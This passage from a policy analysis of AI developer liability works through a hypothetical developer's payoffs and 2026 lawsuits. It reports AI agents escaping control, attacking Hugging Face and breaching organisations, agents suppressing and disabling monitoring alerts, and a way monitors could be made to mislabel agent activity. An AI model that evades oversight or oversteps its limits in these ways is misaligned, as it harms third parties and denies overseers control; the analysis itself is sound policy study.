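| Choice | Strict liability, Marlow can pay everything | Strict liability, Marlow can pay $90 billion | Negligence, victims can always prove what Marlow knew | Negligence, victims can prove it half the time |
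|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Warn and add safeguards | 2.5 | 1.95 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under strict liability, Marlow would warn only if it could pay more than $100 billion. If it had less, the hospitals would bear the worst losses whether or not it warned, so it would save too little by preventing them. Negligence works better here because a careful developer owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so Marlow would warn as long as it could pay $75 billion. Strict liability has the advantage when harm falls on bystanders and the injurer can pay in full, but the limit on Marlow's assets reverses that.

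Negligence has its own weakness because victims must prove what Marlow knew or should have known. If Marlow expects them to succeed only half the time, staying silent is much cheaper than warning. It would warn only if it expected them to succeed more than 83 percent of the time.

Publishing a finding without acting on it doubles Marlow's expected bill, from $0.9 billion (last column) to $1.8 billion (second-to-last column). This matters most for misalignment. If the only remedy were to withdraw the model at a cost of $3 billion, Marlow would neither withdraw it nor publish the finding.

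Competition makes silence even more attractive. Suppose $1 billion of Marlow's cost of warning comes from customers who leave for competitors that sell similar models without warnings. If every developer had to warn at the same time, those customers would have no reason to leave, Marlow's cost would fall to $0.5 billion, and warning would be its cheapest choice in every column. Without such a rule, customers who switch may face the same danger from a developer that hasn't looked for it.

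### The autumn 2026 lawsuits

No court has ruled on the lawsuits of autumn 2026, so they show what plaintiffs can allege and not what they can win.

| Suit | Defendants | Main claims | Evidence of knowledge | Orders sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states, 14 October | OpenAI | False claims that ChatGPT is safe, especially for children | Insiders' warnings; OpenAI's own accounts of its agents | Penalties, damages, limits on self-improving models |
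| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Unfair business practices that endanger the public | Executives' warnings, company papers and a share prospectus | No models more capable than each company's current best |
| California, 16 November | OpenAI | Misleading assurances about testing; public nuisance | OpenAI's past warnings, missed signs and later reports | Changes to its practices, surrender of profits, penalties |

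The eight attorneys general sued separately in their own state courts, but they share the same lawyers and much of the same text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that OpenAI put up a façade of safety, citing the age ratings on its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, among other things. They point to whistleblowers and other internal critics as evidence that OpenAI should have known better.

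Most of that case would stand even if OpenAI had never published anything about its agents. But the states also use OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests agents. According to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Kansas's filing cites the instructions about not answering to "corporations or governments" that OpenAI had voluntarily made public four weeks earlier, on 16 September.

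The states also want the courts to stop OpenAI from building self-improving AI until it can make sure that such systems will respect human values, Reuters reported in *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (Report, 2026). *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying the company had "industry-leading, age-specific protections", though he conceded that no system can be perfect. His reply doesn't address what OpenAI knew, and it is the kind of safety claim the states are attacking.

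Florida, which sued in June, makes the most direct allegation of concealment. McLaughlin reports that the state accuses OpenAI of concealing its chatbot's serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. When the state requested outside oversight in September, OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

In the complaint that Platkin LLP filed on 12 November, the nonprofits describe the companies as "frank" and agree with their warnings, and they accuse nobody of hiding the danger. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, amended two days before the suit, which warned that the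 entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic could hardly have left the subject out.

Saying less would not have kept a company out of this suit. The evidence against Meta includes a mild remark by Mark Zuckerberg about "safety concerns", and the nonprofits are seeking the same order against Meta as against Anthropic. A developer that withheld every test result but whose chief executive gave interviews could face much the same complaint.

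California's case is closest to the concealment cases against GM and Takata because it alleges that the company's conduct contradicted its assurances. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while it broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, a description that fits better with a danger nobody had fully appreciated.

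The state also uses two of OpenAI's later publications, both described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and about a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Hugging Face could have exposed the July attack on its own, but outsiders would have struggled to discover that agents were switching off OpenAI's internal alarms. This is the clearest case so far of a developer's candour giving plaintiffs evidence they might not otherwise have had.

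Silence has not protected OpenAI from California either, since the company's thin answers to subpoenas are one of the state's grievances.

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court treated each of the 80 or so losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be about $400,000. If it counted one violation for every customer who had read a misleading assurance, a million readers would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. Nobody knows how the court would count, but the possible penalties give developers a stronger reason to avoid reassuring claims than to avoid publishing incidents. That would be good if companies stopped overstating their safety, but bad if their lawyers made every safety document vaguer.

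OpenAI has published more misalignment reports than its rivals, and it is the only developer named in the state suits described here. Its spokesman has complained that California singled it out. The suits may be a response to its candour, but OpenAI's agents also carried out the most serious known attack, it kept quiet about the German wiki for weeks, and its chatbot is by far the most popular with teenagers. None of the suits names Anthropic, which disclosed on its own that its models had breached three organisations. The size of the harm and of the company seems to explain this pattern better than candour does, but there are too few developers to separate the two explanations.

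### Making candour cheaper

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that when scrutiny is voluntary, a developer that accepts it creates records that plaintiffs can demand, and can avoid creating them by refusing. A safe harbour would have to solve this problem. Their example is the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

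One solution is to copy aviation, where pilots report near misses to a confidential database that NASA runs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voluntary anonymised database for AI, with compulsory disclosure for severe incidents. Anonymity would be harder to keep than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. A report of hundreds of agents attacking a website, for example, would identify the company at once.

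A safe harbour could instead reduce what a developer owes if it reports promptly. Waiving California's penalty of at most $1 million would save Marlow little. Waiving compensation would save it far more, but would leave the hospitals unpaid and give the developer less reason to fix the hazard. A better design would make protection depend on warning the people in danger and adding safeguards. Negligence rules already do this when courts can recognise reasonable care. Under strict liability with limited assets, the same condition would cut Marlow's cost of warning from $1.95 billion to $1.5 billion, which is less than it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. A more modest rule, like the one for medical devices, would not treat a report as an admission of fault but would still let plaintiffs use the facts in it.

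Outside testers need a different kind of protection. Charnock, Williams and their co-authors want contracts in which a developer promises not to sue testers who act in good faith and within agreed limits. The developer gives up little by making this promise, but the promise does not limit what a hospital or an attorney general can do.

### Disclosure in tiers

SB 53 does not specify what large developers must include in their summaries of risks from internal models. Charnock, Moreno and their co-authors proposed that the summaries cover how internal models differ from public ones, how long they work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can fool its monitors. Under their proposal, the public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted auditors would get the sensitive details through secure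 channels. Developers could delay publishing anything that would reveal their plans.

The paper accepts several objections. If a developer revealed that it was moving computing power from customers to its own research, rivals might hurry to do the same. A summary also can't protect a developer from a regulator who reads the full version and dislikes it. The paper still argues that finding bad practices early is in a developer's own interest. That is true when a fix is cheap, but Marlow's figures show that it can be false when a fix is expensive and victims would struggle to prove what the developer knew.

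Tiered disclosure can also fail to warn the people at risk. Hospitals would see only the public summary, which might not mention them. A further tier that gave those at risk enough detail to protect themselves would come closer to the ordinary duty to warn.

Numbers in a public summary may also mislead. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, support tiered disclosure but point out that nobody can check estimates of catastrophic risk against past events, because the catastrophes have not happened. Many current methods cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their estimates may be lower bounds, and a reader who took one as the total risk would be too reassured.

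### Assessors inside the company

In March 2026 a researcher from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how it monitors its own agents. He found that changing one software setting could mislabel an agent's activity, making the monitors much less likely to check it. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from their report.

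Charnock, Williams and their co-authors want this kind of access to become permanent. Evaluators would have roughly the same access as the company's senior safety staff and would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details, but not findings just because they were unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved problems to the board and, as a last resort, to the government.

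Some objections are practical. Evaluators may learn trade secrets or grow too friendly with their hosts during a long stay, and qualified people are scarce. Rotating evaluators and making them wait before joining a competitor would reduce the risks of leaked secrets and overfamiliarity, but evaluators would have less experience and be somewhat harder to recruit.

The legal objection is harder to answer, because the risk to the developer is also what makes the assessment useful. In the table, an assessor's record of Marlow's finding would make it much easier for victims to prove what Marlow knew, so Marlow would choose to warn. But Marlow would be $0.6 billion worse off than if it had stayed silent with no assessor. A developer in that position would host assessors only if it expected good results, gained enough in reputation, or could keep the findings private. Some proposals include an exit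 clause that allows the last of these. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but the reports that reached the public would then be mostly reassuring.

Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have both committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators, which suggests that reputation has some influence. Much will depend on the terms, because Amodei's proposal would let a developer redact legally privileged material. The dispute over Meta's research shows how involved lawyers can become in safety findings. A developer could hide its worst results by routing them through its legal department, without breaking the rule against redacting unfavourable findings.

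### What insurers could demand

An insurer that has to pay for disasters wants to know how likely they are. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should test AI systems before covering them, set premiums partly by the results, and share data on incidents. Insurers usually set prices from years of past claims, but AI agents change too fast for that, so insurers would have to rely heavily on the tests. Trout and colleagues cite a precedent in medicine, where researchers pooled malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices that helped cut deaths sharply.

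The lead writer works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the plan. The plan also has gaps, since insurers may keep what they learn private and are already writing AI exclusions into their policies, which removes their reason to ask about hazards. More than 80 percent of business deployments rely on three providers of underlying models, so one defect could produce claims from many businesses at once. Trout and colleagues think that coverage in the billions is achievable by 2030, but that the largest risks would need other arrangements, such as a mutual fund owned by developers or a government backstop.

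Marlow's figures show why insurance would probably have to be compulsory. If Marlow had to carry $20 billion of cover at a premium that matched the risk, staying silent would cost it $2.2 billion and warning would cost $2.05 billion, so it would warn. If insurance were optional, it would go uninsured and stay silent, at a cost of $1.8 billion. The premium would also have to depend on whether Marlow had warned the hospitals, so the insurer would need to see the test results.
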